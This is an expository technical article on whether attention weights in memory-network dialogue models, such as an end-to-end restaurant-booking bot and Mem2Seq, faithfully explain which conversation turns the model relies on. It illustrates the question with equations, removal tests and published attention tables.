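# Attention over conversation history as an explanation of what a dialogue model relies on

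## How a dialogue model stores a conversation and reads it back

A neural dialogue model is a program that learns from transcripts of earlier conversations how to reply to people. Many such models store the turns of the current conversation in memory and read them back before each reply. To do this, the model gives every stored turn an attention weight between 0 and 1 and mixes the turns in those proportions. Researchers can print the weights as a table or as a coloured picture called a heatmap, which looks very much like a record of which turns the model used. Since about 2019, researchers in natural language processing have argued over whether these weights explain what a model does.

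*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) prints a conversation between a user and a restaurant-booking bot, with the model's attention weights next to each turn. The user asks for a table in Paris and, over the next few turns, mentions Indian food, a party of six and a moderate price range. The bot replies with the correct database query (Indian, Paris, six, moderate). In the model's last pass over the memory, about nine tenths of the weight falls on the four turns that contain those facts. The bot may well have got the query right because it used those turns, but the weights alone don't establish this. We also need to know something about what the model does with a weight after computing it.

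### Turning a conversation into vectors

The booking bot is an end-to-end memory network. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design for answering questions about very short stories and for predicting the next word of a text. *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Dodge, Gane and colleagues, 2015) adapted it to conversations about films, and the bot closely follows that version.

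The network first reduces each turn to a bag of words, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary (3,747 words in the booking tasks) that marks which words the turn contains. Word order disappears. "French instead of Indian" and "Indian instead of French" come out identical, which is a real loss when a user is changing an order. A matrix A, which the network learns in training, then converts the bag into a vector of d numbers. This vector is the memory slot for the turn:

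mᵢ = A Φ(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the turn and Φ is the operation that makes the bag. One can think of A as a dictionary of short vectors, one for each word. The slot is then the sum of the vectors for the words in the turn. In the best model for complete booking conversations, d is 32, so everything the network keeps from a turn has to fit into 32 numbers.

A bag of words doesn't record who spoke or when, so Bordes and colleagues add artificial words to the vocabulary, 1,000 for positions in the conversation and two for the speakers, and put the appropriate ones in each bag. The model stores database queries in memory as bot turns and the returned facts as user turns, with one fact per slot. A full booking conversation averages 55 lines, about 24 of which are database facts.

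The same matrix A turns the user's latest utterance, which is not stored in the memory, into a query vector q, and the network compares q with every memory slot. In the Paris example, the latest user turn is silence, which the transcript records with a special marker, because the bot has just promised to look into some options. The query therefore starts out without "Paris", "Indian", "six" or "moderate", and all four have to come from the memory.

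### Hops

To read the memory, the network takes the inner product of the query with each slot. That is, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score to slots that point the same way as the query. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares:

pᵢ = exp(q · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · mⱼ)

The share pᵢ is the attention weight of slot i, and the weights always sum to 1. For three slots with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

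Then the network adds the slots together in these proportions and passes the sum through a second learned matrix, R:

o = R Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ

Applying R to the weighted sum gives the same result as applying it to each slot before summing, so slot i contributes its value vector, R mᵢ, scaled by its weight pᵢ. The value vector determines what the slot adds to the model's state and the weight determines how much, so a weight's effect on the reply depends on both. In the original network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the weights and value vectors are less closely linked because a separate matrix produces the value vectors. The features a slot adds to the state need not be the ones that determined its weight.

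Finally the network adds the result to the query:

q₂ = q + o

This completes one hop, which is one read of the whole memory. The network can repeat the procedure with q₂ in place of q, which gives new weights over the same slots, and so on for a fixed number of hops N.

Wu (2019), in *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, uses an example from the story questions to illustrate why a model might read the same memory more than once. The story has five sentences, among them that Greg is a frog, that Brian is a frog and that Brian is yellow, and the question asks what colour Greg is. The sentence containing the answer does not mention Greg, so comparing it with the question helps little. In the first hop most of the weight falls on Greg being a frog, in the second on Brian being a frog, and in the third on Brian being yellow. In one comparison by Sukhbaatar and colleagues,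 networks with one or two hops got about half the questions of this type wrong (47.4% and 51.3%), and a network with three hops got 3.5% wrong. These error rates suggest that a third hop is useful. Wu makes a different and stronger claim, that the model can answer yellow "because of the attention on" the sentence about Brian's colour, which is the same inference as in the Paris example.

After the last hop the booking bot does not compose a sentence. It picks one from a fixed list of 4,212 candidates, which includes every bot utterance and every database query in the data for the simulated tasks. Each candidate y becomes a bag of words, a third learned matrix W turns the bag into a vector, and the network takes its inner product with the final query:

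score(y) = q_{N+1} · W Φ(y)

Another softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable candidate is the reply.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts A, R and W together. For each bot turn in the training transcripts, the network computes a probability for every candidate, and the training procedure adjusts the matrices slightly to make the transcript's reply more probable. Training scores only the reply. It uses no labels for which turns the network should attend to, and it doesn't penalize weights that a person would find absurd as long as the right reply ranks first.

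Earlier memory networks were trained with labels marking the sentences that supported each answer. The network in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) chose the highest-scoring sentence, then used it to choose a second, and it learned from the correct supporting sentences as well as the correct answers. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced this hard choice with the softmax, which varies smoothly and so allows training from answers alone. Accuracy was only slightly lower. With 10,000 training questions per task, their best network had a mean error of 4.2%, compared with 3.2% for the network trained with labels.

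The end-to-end network's loss of interpretability is harder to measure. In the labelled network, a high score at least reflects training on sentences that the dataset marks as support. The end-to-end network is trained only so that its weights, value vectors and candidate vectors together tend to produce the right reply. Putting weight on the relevant turns may well be the easiest way to do that, but the training objective doesn't require it.

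### The five booking tasks

The booking conversations come from a simulator, with 1,000 training conversations per task. Per-response accuracy is the percentage of replies the model gets right. Per-dialogue accuracy is the percentage of conversations in which it gets every reply right, which matters because one wrong reply can ruin a booking. The table gives per-response accuracy, with per-dialogue accuracy in brackets, for the memory network and for a simpler baseline without attention.

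| Task | What the bot has to do | Memory network | Baseline without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for any missing details (cuisine, place, party size, price range), then issue the database query | 99.9 (99.6) | 100 (100) |
| 2 | Update the query when the user changes the request, one to four times | 100 (100) | 68.4 (0) |
| 3 | Offer the restaurants found, highest rating first, until the user accepts one | 74.9 (2.0) | 64.9 (0) |
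| 4 | Give the phone number or address of a chosen restaurant, or both | 59.5 (3.0) | 57.2 (0) |
| 5 | Conduct a full conversation that combines the other four | 96.1 (49.4) | 75.4 (0) |

Accuracy per reply and accuracy per conversation can differ widely. On task 5, the memory network gets 96.1% of replies right but only about half of the conversations. An average conversation there has 18 bot turns. If each reply independently had a 96.1% chance of being right, all 18 would be right about 49% of the time, so independent mistakes would be enough to account for the gap. The number of hops also affects accuracy on some of these tasks. On task 3, Bordes and colleagues report 64.8% of replies right with one hop and 74.7% with two.

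The baseline adds up the word vectors of its input and compares the total with each candidate. Dodge and colleagues describe their own version of it as a memory network with no attention over memory. On task 1, which requires the kind of query in the Paris example, the baseline receives the whole conversation as a single bag of words and solves the task completely. So a model without attention weights issues such queries as reliably as the bot does. The bot is a different model and may still depend on its weights. But a correct reply beneath a sensible-looking heatmap is rather weak evidence that the pattern in the heatmap produced the reply, at least on a task that can be solved without attention.

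### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

To say that a model used a turn is to say something about what would have happened without it. A model relies on a turn, for a given reply, if removing or changing that turn would change the reply or its probability. For the Paris bot, one could delete "we will be six", run the network again and see how far the probability of the correct query drops. This is a removal test. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give the corresponding measure for a single input word:

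f(x) − f(x with xᵢ erased)

where f is the model's output for the answer in question. The same subtraction works for whole turns, at the cost of one extra run per turn. An attention weight, on the other hand, comes out of a single run, and whether it predicts the result of the subtraction is something one has to go and check.

Removing part of the conversation has its own problems. Bastings and Filippova point out that the shortened input may look unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the input is strange, even if no important information is missing. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds that such an intervention may test only one sort of dependence. For example, if the user mentions Paris twice, deleting either mention could leave the reply untouched, while deleting both could change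 it substantially. How much the reply relies on one turn therefore always depends on what else remains in the conversation.

An explanation can also be accurate without being convincing, or the reverse. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. These are now usually called faithful and plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and a plausible one as one that people find convincing.

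They also give a fictional case that shows how much the two can differ. A system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions because the better-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at any of them. Sun treats this practical benefit as a third quality, utility, and finds that highlights with high faithfulness scores are still not necessarily good indicators of how a model uses the context it receives.

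Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. On that view, a single heatmap, whether good or misleading, does not show whether heatmaps in general can be trusted.

Some of the disagreement over attention comes from the word "explanation", which can mean an account of what caused a reply, a summary that helps a user understand it, or an aid for a developer looking for faults. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on which sense is meant. If a plausible reconstruction is enough, it does not matter that other weights would have produced the same answer. That should worry someone who wants the one true link between input and output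 much more. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers often fail to state who the explanation is for, and that the implied reader is typically a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most. Plausibility is of little use to this reader, because a model need not work the way people expect.

People explain things for a similar mix of purposes. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), lists learning, checking someone's understanding, teaching, assigning blame, and persuasion, and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. To infer from the Paris heatmap that the bot got its query right because it used those four turns is to make a causal claim. Even if the heatmap doesn't support that claim, it could still help a customer follow the conversation or give a developer an idea of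 where to look first.

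## What the model's equations say an attention weight means

The booking bot chooses a reply by comparing each candidate with its final query. That query is the vector of the latest utterance plus what each hop added, so one can calculate how much each stored turn contributed to a candidate's score. This gives the attention weight a precise meaning, though a narrower one than a heatmap suggests.

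### The score as a sum over turns

Write p_{i,h} for the weight of slot i in hop h. Each hop adds R Σᵢ p_{i,h} mᵢ to the query, and Bordes and colleagues use the same slots and the same matrix R in every hop. After N hops the query is therefore

q_{N+1} = q + Σᵢ Pᵢ R mᵢ

where Pᵢ = p_{i,1} + … + p_{i,N} is the slot's total weight over all the hops. Now write w_y for the candidate's vector, W Φ(y), and take the inner product of both sides with it:

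score(y) = q · w_y + Σᵢ Pᵢ (R mᵢ · w_y)

The candidate's score is a sum of terms. The first comes directly from the latest utterance. Each of the others is one slot's total weight multiplied by the match between that slot's value vector and the candidate.

The Paris conversation has three hops, so the total weights sum to 3. The turn about a moderate price gets 0.75, Indian food 0.59, the party of six 0.39 and Paris 0.38. Together, these four turns get 70% of the total, compared with 90% in the last hop alone. An early silence from the user, which contains no facts about the booking, gets 0.32, nearly as much as the Paris turn, because it has the largest weight in the first hop. The equation gives the last hop no special status, so the last column alone makes attention look more concentrated on the four booking turns than it is across all the hops that contribute to the score.

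We would need the matches to finish the calculation, but Bordes and colleagues print only the weights. The user's opening "hi" has a total weight of 0.09, so if its match with the chosen query were 2, it would contribute 0.18, more than the price turn would with a match of 0.2. Nobody would expect a greeting to match so strongly, but that expectation comes from what we know about restaurants and greetings, not from the heatmap.

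### Why one reply beats another

A user who asks why the bot gave a certain reply usually wants to know why it gave that reply and not some other. For two candidates A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

score(A) − score(B) = q · (w_A − w_B) + Σᵢ Pᵢ R mᵢ · (w_A − w_B)

The final softmax turns this difference into odds. If A leads by s, A is exp(s) times as probable as B.

The total weights Pᵢ are the same for both candidates, because the network finishes reading its memory before it compares any candidate with the query. The Paris heatmap is shown with the chosen candidate, the correct database query, but it applies equally to the 4,211 rejected candidates. The weights help determine the final query, so different weights might have led the network to choose another candidate. But the vectors determine why this final query suits one candidate better than another.

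The booking task that asks for phone numbers and addresses shows how much can depend on those vectors. The memory network gets only 59.5% of replies right, which Bordes and colleagues attribute to word vectors too similar for the network to tell one phone number from another. In a variant of the model, they add a special word to a candidate's bag whenever the candidate contains, for example, a phone number that also occurs in the conversation. This changes how the network represents candidates but not the equations for reading the memory, and accuracy rises to 100%. They trained the variant separately, so its weights may differ too. Still, the result suggests that the original network's trouble lay largely in the matching, which a heatmap doesn't show.

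A match can also be negative, while softmax weights are always positive, so a turn with a large weight may count heavily against the reply the bot gives. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens (2025)* offers some support for reading high weights as a sign of importance. It analyses a simple text classifier with one layer of softmax attention and finds that training leads the attention to select the words most correlated with the labels. But some of these words correlate with one label and some with the other, and the weight on a word doesn't show which.

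### A worked example with three turns

Suppose a model makes a single hop over three stored turns, and the latest utterance favours neither reply A nor reply B. The turns have weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Their value vectors favour A over B by 0, +3 and −3. A's lead is then

0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.10 × (−3) = 0.3

so A wins. Now delete one turn at a time. The query stays the same in a one-hop model, so the softmax simply shares the deleted turn's weight among the others in proportion to what they already had. The probabilities below assume that A and B are the only candidates.

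| Turn deleted | Weights of the remaining turns | A's lead over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.3 | 57% |
| The turn with weight 0.70 | 0.667, 0.333 | 1.0 | 73% |
| The turn with weight 0.20 | 0.875, 0.125 | −0.375 | 41% |
| The turn with weight 0.10 | 0.778, 0.222 | 0.667 | 66% |

The one dark cell in a heatmap of this model would mark a turn that favours neither reply, and reply A does better without that turn. Most people would still take it to be the reason for A. Removing a different turn, which has a weight of 0.20, changes the model's reply from A to B.

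The model still relies on the heavy turn, because deleting it changes the probability of A. The turn takes up weight that would otherwise go to turns that favour one reply or the other, which keeps the replies' probabilities close. If we ignore direction, the three deletions change A's lead by 0.70, 0.675 and 0.367, in the same order as the weights. A researcher who compared the weights only with the size of the effect would find perfect agreement in rank and could easily miss that the heaviest turn was reducing A's lead.

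The general rule for a one-hop model is short. If A leads by L and turn i favours A by dᵢ, deleting the turn changes the lead by

pᵢ (L − dᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ)

So the weight matters, but it multiplies the gap between how much this turn favours A and A's current overall lead, L. Deleting a turn that favours A by exactly L leaves that lead unchanged, whether the turn's weight is 0.01 or 0.90. The numbers in the example are invented, and only removal tests on real models can show how often trained networks behave like this.

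### The latest utterance and the early hops

The latest utterance's own term, q · w_y, has no attention weight and no row in the heatmap, yet the booking experiments suggest it may be enough to determine many replies. Bordes and colleagues' baseline without attention did best when given only the latest utterance on three tasks: updating a request, offering restaurants, and giving out phone numbers or addresses. With that input, it chose the right reply more than half of the time on each task, and on the last it did almost as well as the memory network.

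This means that, for more than half of the replies, the memory network could have picked the reply from the latest utterance without using the history, though it doesn't prove that the network did so. A heatmap wouldn't show this. The softmax makes the weights in each hop sum to 1, so the earlier turns receive the same total weight whether or not the reply depends on them.

The score formula also takes the weights as given, and in a model with several hops the early reads help to set the later weights. In the second hop, the raw score of slot i is

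q₂ · mᵢ = q · mᵢ + Σⱼ p_{j,1} (R mⱼ · mᵢ)

Each slot j that the first hop reads can therefore raise or lower slot i's weight in the second hop. This indirect effect may be large even if slot j's value vector matches no candidate.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues give an example in which this seems to happen. In a short story, John takes some milk and then moves to the hallway. The question is where the milk is. The network puts 0.88 of its weight on "John took the milk there" in the first hop and all of it there in the second. In the third hop, all of the weight moves to "John moved to the hallway", and the network answers correctly. The question doesn't mention John, so the third hop presumably finds the right sentence because the first two added something about him to the query.

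The third hop shows where the word "hallway" came from. But the weights don't show whether deleting the sentence about taking the milk would also ruin the answer. Deleting it could make the third hop attend to a different sentence, or it might not, because the story also contains "John dropped the milk", which could supply the same name.

### Does including the match help?

The same kind of sum can be computed for transformers, the networks behind current large language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the input and adds its result to a running vector for each word. *DecompX (2023)* follows each input word's contribution through a transformer classifier to its output layer, giving each possible label its own list of contributions that sum to that label's score. *DePass (2025)* similarly splits a language model's score for a particular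 output word into one part per input word. Either method can give different explanations for different answers, which a single heatmap cannot do. Vector-norm analysis, which multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector, is more informative than the weight alone. However, a length has no sign and doesn't depend on the candidate answer, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered that answer's score.

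Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested whether the match adds anything in practice. They gave language models long texts with one planted fact and asked questions whose answers depended on the fact's meaning. They scored each attention head by multiplying its weight on the fact by the match between what the head writes and the vector for the answer word. This product has the same form as a slot's term in the booking bot's score. In their illustration, two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is the name Yuki. The head with a weight of 0.30 contributes almost nothing to the answer, while the head with a weight of 0.08 contributes strongly.

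To check the scores, they disabled the 50 highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing each head's query with a fixed average. A measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. When they ranked the heads by attention weight alone and kept the rest of the method the same, disabling the top 50 reduced the overlap to 0.148. So ranking by attention weight already found the important heads fairly well, and ranking by the scores found them better.

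The full product did better than the weights alone on two of the other five models and about equally well on two more. On the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, the weights alone picked the more important heads: disabling 20 of them left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 after disabling 20 chosen by the product. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the match mainly makes the method more reliable. They ranked heads, and a ranking of conversation turns might come out differently, but their results suggest that ignoring the match loses useful information in large trained models too.

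### How other designs change the reading

Adding up a slot's weights over the hops works for the booking bot because the slot has one value vector throughout. In the original network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the matrices that produce the slots and their value vectors can differ from hop to hop. Slot i then contributes

Σₕ p_{i,h} (c_{i,h} · w_y)

where c_{i,h} is its value vector in hop h. A weight of 0.5 in the first hop and a weight of 0.5 in the third may have opposite effects on the same candidate, so their sum has no clear meaning. In one arrangement, the vectors that a hop reads are the same ones that the next hop compares with the query. In another, the matrices stay the same across hops, but a further learned matrix H transforms the query at every update. With three hops, the first read passes through H twice and the last doesn't pass through it at all, so identical value vectors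 still end up contributing differently.

Their most accurate network on the story questions also sets the negative numbers in the query to zero after each hop. The query is then no longer a simple sum, because what one slot adds can determine whether another slot's contribution is kept. There is therefore no single obvious way to divide the credit between them.

Liu and Perez (2016), in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks*, put a learned gate on each read. The gate g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current query, and the update becomes

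q_{h+1} = g ⊙ o + (1 − g) ⊙ q_h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With a gate near zero, the model can put all its weight on one turn and take almost nothing from it. Liu and Perez intend this, since they want the network to learn when to skip its memory. A wide-open gate has another effect, because it overwrites what earlier hops put into the query. If every gate in a three-hop network stood at 0.5, an eighth of the first read would survive to the end, compared with half of the last. A heatmap gives both columns the same scale.

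The gates raised average accuracy on the story questions from 94.1% to 96.3% with 10,000 training questions per task. In a comparison by Wu, the gated network got every reply right in 52.5% of full booking conversations, against 49.4% for the ordinary network. A reader would need to see the gates as well as the attention weights to interpret the gated network's weights.

Some models mix information from different turns. A recurrent encoder reads a text in order and updates a running vector at each word, so its vector for one word also contains some information about others. Wu describes a model called GLMP that runs such an encoder over the conversation in both directions and adds the results to the memory slots. The slot for "Paris" can then hold some information about what the user said before and after it. A weight on that slot applies to all of this information, and setting the weight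 to zero doesn't remove the word's influence, because the neighbouring slots also contain some information about "Paris".

The model appears to use the traces. When Wu left out this step in a one-hop version, accuracy on full booking conversations with unfamiliar names fell from 92.0% to 86.2%. On conversations with an in-car assistant, a score for mentioning the right names and facts fell from 57.3 to 48.0.

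In another of Wu's models, the dynamic query memory network, even a turn with an attention weight of practically zero can affect the reply. After each hop, a recurrent network runs through all the slots in order, and the model adds the recurrent network's final state to the query along with the ordinary weighted read. Every turn enters this extra path regardless of its weight. The model got every reply right in 88.7% of full booking conversations. The extra path also gives each slot its own query in the next hop, so we can't say how much each change contributed to the gain, but the attention weights may leave out something important.

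### Hard selection

The older memory networks selected only one sentence at each step, which supports a firmer conclusion than softmax attention does. If the network didn't select a turn at a given step, it read nothing from that turn at that step. Deleting the turn wouldn't change the selection, because the selected turn would still have the highest score. With a softmax, every slot has a positive weight, so an entry of 0.000 in a table is a rounded number, and deleting any slot changes the weights of all the others.

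Even here, the conclusion applies to only one step. The network may read an unselected turn at another step, and a recurrent encoder may already have copied part of that turn into the selected slot. The selection also doesn't show what information the network used from the chosen sentence or why that led to the reply.

Hard selection also depended heavily on the labels that mark supporting sentences. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced these labels with a rule of thumb. The first selected sentence had to share a word with the question, and the second had to share words with both the first sentence and the answer. With 1,000 training questions per task, this network had a mean error of 40.2%, compared with 12.4% for their best softmax network.

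### Mem2Seq, where the weights are the output

One kind of dialogue model, the pointer network, uses its attention weights directly as the probabilities of the words it might output, as *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains. *Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) comb用this idea with the repeated hops of a memory network. The resulting model is the strongest case for reading attention as an explanation.

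Mem2Seq generates its replies one word at a time. Each memory slot holds either a single word of the conversation, marked with its speaker and time, or a database fact with three parts, such as (The Westin, distance, 5 miles). When the model copies from a database slot, it outputs the last part, "5 miles". A first memory network reads the conversation and produces a starting vector. For each word of the reply, a recurrent network then takes the previous word and produces a new query hₜ. A second memory network uses that query to read the conversation and the facts in one, three or six hops.

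This gives two sets of probabilities for the next word:

P_vocab = softmax(W₁ [hₜ ; o₁])

P_copy = the attention weights in the last hop

The brackets join the query and the result of the first hop, o₁, into one long vector. P_vocab covers the ordinary vocabulary, and P_copy covers the memory slots. The memory has an extra slot, the sentinel, that stands for "don't copy". If the sentinel gets the largest last-hop weight, the model takes the most probable word from P_vocab. Otherwise, the model outputs the word in the slot with the largest weight.

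Several of the earlier difficulties disappear for copied words. No value vector comes between the last-hop weight and the output, so a large weight can't count against the word in its slot. The slots are the candidates, so the weights show which one scored highest and by how much. The model also computes new weights for each word of the reply. In one example, a driver is looking for a car park, and Mem2Seq names the Civic Center garage and copies its address from the database. The last-hop heatmap has a sharp peak at the fact that holds the address, so we can be fairly confident that the address came from there.

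For the other words, the same heatmap shows little more than a peak at the sentinel. Mem2Seq takes the word "is" in the reply about the garage from its vocabulary, using probabilities that depend on the query and the first hop. Tracing that word back to the conversation history would require the first-hop weights and their value vectors, as for the booking bot. Madotto and colleagues list a "pointer ratio" for each dataset, which appears to be the share of reply words that a model could copy. It is 0.60 for full booking conversations and 0.42 for the in-car assistant. If so, last-hop heatmaps don't show the source of 40% of the reply words in the booking conversations and 58% in the in-car ones.

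#### Loose first hops and sharp last hops

Madotto and colleagues expected the first hop to spread its weight loosely while gathering information and the last hop to focus sharply on one word. Their heatmaps fit this. In a restaurant recommendation, the first hop divides its weight about equally over five options, and by the third hop nearly all of it is on one. They also observe that the model tends to make mistakes when the last hop isn't sharp. When they plot the queries used to generate each word, those for copied words and vocabulary words are mixed in the first hop and form clearer groups in the sixth.

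The last hop is sharp because it is trained to be, so its sharpness reveals little about how the model reasons. For every word in a training reply, the pointer has a label, either the one slot it should copy from or the sentinel, and training penalizes any weight placed elsewhere. The labels affect the first hop only indirectly, so a loose first hop and a sharp last hop are roughly what one would expect.

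Adding hops also gives mixed results. On the recommendation task, going from one hop to three raised the share of correct replies from 87.0% to 94.5%. On navigation questions to the in-car assistant, the score for naming the right places and facts fell from 24.6 with one hop to 20.0 with three and 4.4 with six. Later hops may refine what the first one gathers, but they don't do so reliably.

The labels come from string matching, and if the expected word occurs in several slots, the label is the last one. So if a user asks for Paris and the bot later repeats the name, the model learns to point at the repetition, even though the bot mentions Paris because the user asked for it. The rule can also pick the wrong fact. In one of the in-car examples, a pizza restaurant and a café are both 4 miles away. The label for "4 miles" is whichever fact comes last in memory, even if the reply is about the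 other place. In that case, the last-hop weight correctly shows which slot supplied the string, but the fact in that slot has nothing to do with the question.

#### Where a word came from and why the model chose it

Because the last-hop weights come from a softmax, the odds between two slots i and j depend only on the last query, q_K:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = q_K · (mᵢ − mⱼ)

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the vectors that the last hop compares with the query. That query contains hₜ and the results of all the earlier hops, and hₜ depends on the starting vector and the words generated so far. Suppose we want to know why Mem2Seq copied the address of the Civic Center garage and not that of a hotel. An obvious reason is that the driver asked for parking. The words of that request may have almost no weight in the last hop but still affect the choice through the query, so deleting them could change which address the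 model copies.

When a user asked for somewhere to get hot tea, Mem2Seq suggested two cafés and said both were 6 miles away, but one was only 1 mile away. If the model copied the wrong distance from another café's entry, a heatmap would correctly show the source and might help a developer spot the mistake, but it wouldn't explain why the pointer went to that entry. Wu lists copying the wrong name or fact as one of Mem2Seq's two main faults, along with clumsy or ungrammatical sentences.

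In other copying models even the source of a word can be uncertain. Wu's dialogue state tracker, which fills in a form with the user's wishes, uses a soft gate that mixes the two sets of probabilities:

P(word) = g × P_vocab(word) + (1 − g) × P_copy(word)

If g is 0.95, copying adds only 0.045 to the probability of a word with a copy weight of 0.90. If the word is also in the vocabulary, most of its probability may come from there, but a heatmap of the copy weights would still show a bright cell over the user's turn.

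One can also trace which parts of the query gave a slot the highest weight. The raw score before the softmax is an inner product, so when the query is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of their contributions. For transformers, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances (2026)* separates a query into a component for the order of items, a component for the words themselves and a remainder, then calculates how much each adds to a position's raw score. In Mem2Seq, one could similarly split q_K into hₜ and the contributions of the slots that earlier hops read. A developer could then find out whether the garage's address got the highest weight because of something an earlier hop read or because of the recurrent network's state, though tracing that state back to the driver's words would take further work.

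## What published attention tables show, and how their authors read them

Researchers who publish an attention table usually add a caption explaining what the model was doing. Bordes and colleagues print five such tables, four from the simulated booking tasks and one from chats with a human concierge service. They are franker than most, since they call the attention wrong in two of the five. The printed weights and the accuracy results support some captions much better than others.

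### One booking conversation in four tables

All four booking tables come from one model, a three-hop network trained on full conversations. They also seem to come from a single conversation, since the turn numbers and events continue from one table to the next. The user asks for Indian food in Paris, switches to French food, hears about a restaurant and asks for its address. The accuracy figures for the first four tasks come from other networks, which Bordes and colleagues selected separately for each task.

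| What the bot has to do | Reply | Largest weights in the last hop | Caption, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the query | Right | Moderate price 0.405, Indian food 0.238 | Attention on the four turns with the details |
| Update the query | Right | French food 0.683, moderate price 0.096 | Attention on the original query and the update |
| Offer the best-rated restaurant | Right | Restaurant 1's party size 0.745, French food 0.147 | Attention wrong, reply right by luck |
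| Give the address | Wrong | Restaurant 1's price 0.369, restaurant 2's location 0.193 | Attention wrong overall |

In the first table, the Paris example, the four turns with the details hold 52% of the weight in the first hop, 68% in the second and 90% in the third. Bordes and colleagues write that the model learns to direct its attention to these turns and that more hops strengthen the signal, and the weights in this one run are consistent with that.

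The user's earlier silence probably has the largest first-hop weight (0.181) because the latest utterance, which sets the first query, is also silence. The second table fits this explanation, since its latest utterance is silence too and the two stored silences have the second and third largest first-hop weights. The first-hop weights may therefore show little more than which turns share words with the query.

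The remark about hops is harder to defend. The best network for this task had only one hop, and the baseline solves the task without attention, so the task doesn't require gathering weight on the four turns over three hops.

The updated query has to combine French food with three details from earlier in the conversation. Bordes and colleagues write that the model correctly focuses on two turns, the original query and the request for French food. The request gets most of the weight in the last hop. The original query gets 0.062, 0.113 and 0.043 in the three hops. It ranks second in the middle hop but fourth in the last, behind the request for French food, the turn about a moderate price, and the turn about Indian food, which the user no longer wants.

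The three details also occur in the user's earlier turns. Across all the hops, the turns about Paris, the party of six and the moderate price have a total weight of 0.57, compared with 0.22 for the original query. The bot may have taken the details from either place, and deleting the original query might not change the reply. The history as a whole probably matters, because the memory network masters this task and the baseline without attention doesn't, but the table doesn't show which turns mattered.

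#### A right reply with odd attention

In the third table, the bot should offer the restaurant with the highest rating. It correctly offers restaurant 1, but in the last hop 0.745 of the attention goes to the fact that restaurant 1 takes parties of six. The fact that gives its rating gets 0.016, 0.002 and 0.000 across the three hops. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the attention is wrong and that the bot was lucky.

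The task results support them, since their best network almost never completes a conversation. Liu and Perez's gated network later got the same share of replies right (74.9%), with or without extra words marking entity types, and completed no conversations. The correct replies are presumably mostly ones that don't require the bot to sort anything.

The attention table may still be a fairly accurate picture of what the bot did, if the bot used a bad method and settled on a restaurant without comparing ratings. Every stored fact includes the name of its restaurant, so the slot about restaurant 1's party size also contains the name that the reply needs. Facts about restaurant 1 hold 84% of the weight in the last hop. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from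 a model that reasons badly or from a faulty explanation method, and that nobody can tell which by visual inspection.

The low weight on the rating is better evidence than a low weight usually is, because this network encodes each fact separately and no other slot carries restaurant 1's rating. The party-size fact has about 60 times the rating's total weight, so the rating would need a match about 60 times as strong to contribute as much to the score. The rating could still have affected the later hops a little through the first hop.

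However, Bordes and colleagues print only the rows they consider to have meaningful attention. These rows hold nearly all the weight in the last hop but only 55% in the first. The ratings of the other two restaurants are among the missing rows, so a reader can't check whether the bot gave them any weight in the first hop.

#### A wrong reply and a tested diagnosis

In the fourth table, the user asks for the address of restaurant 1 and the bot gives the address of restaurant 8. The turn numbering allows for facts about only three restaurants, so the address in the reply apparently occurs nowhere in the conversation, and no attention weight could point to its source. The three facts that contain addresses together get 0.003 of the attention weight in the last hop.

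Bordes and colleagues call the attention "globally wrong", but they also blame word vectors that are too similar to distinguish addresses. They tested the second explanation by adding the words that mark entity types, which raised accuracy on this task from 59.5% to 100%. None of their other captions has such direct support.

The test was easier than the printed example, though. Conversations in this task contain seven database facts on average, which is the number the database holds on one restaurant, so marking the address that occurs in the conversation almost identifies the answer. The printed conversation has three addresses to choose from. On full conversations, the same change lowered the ordinary memory network's share of correct replies from 96.1% to 93.4% and its share of completed conversations from 49.4% to 19.7%. There is no attention table for the repaired network, so we don't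 know whether its weights moved to the addresses.

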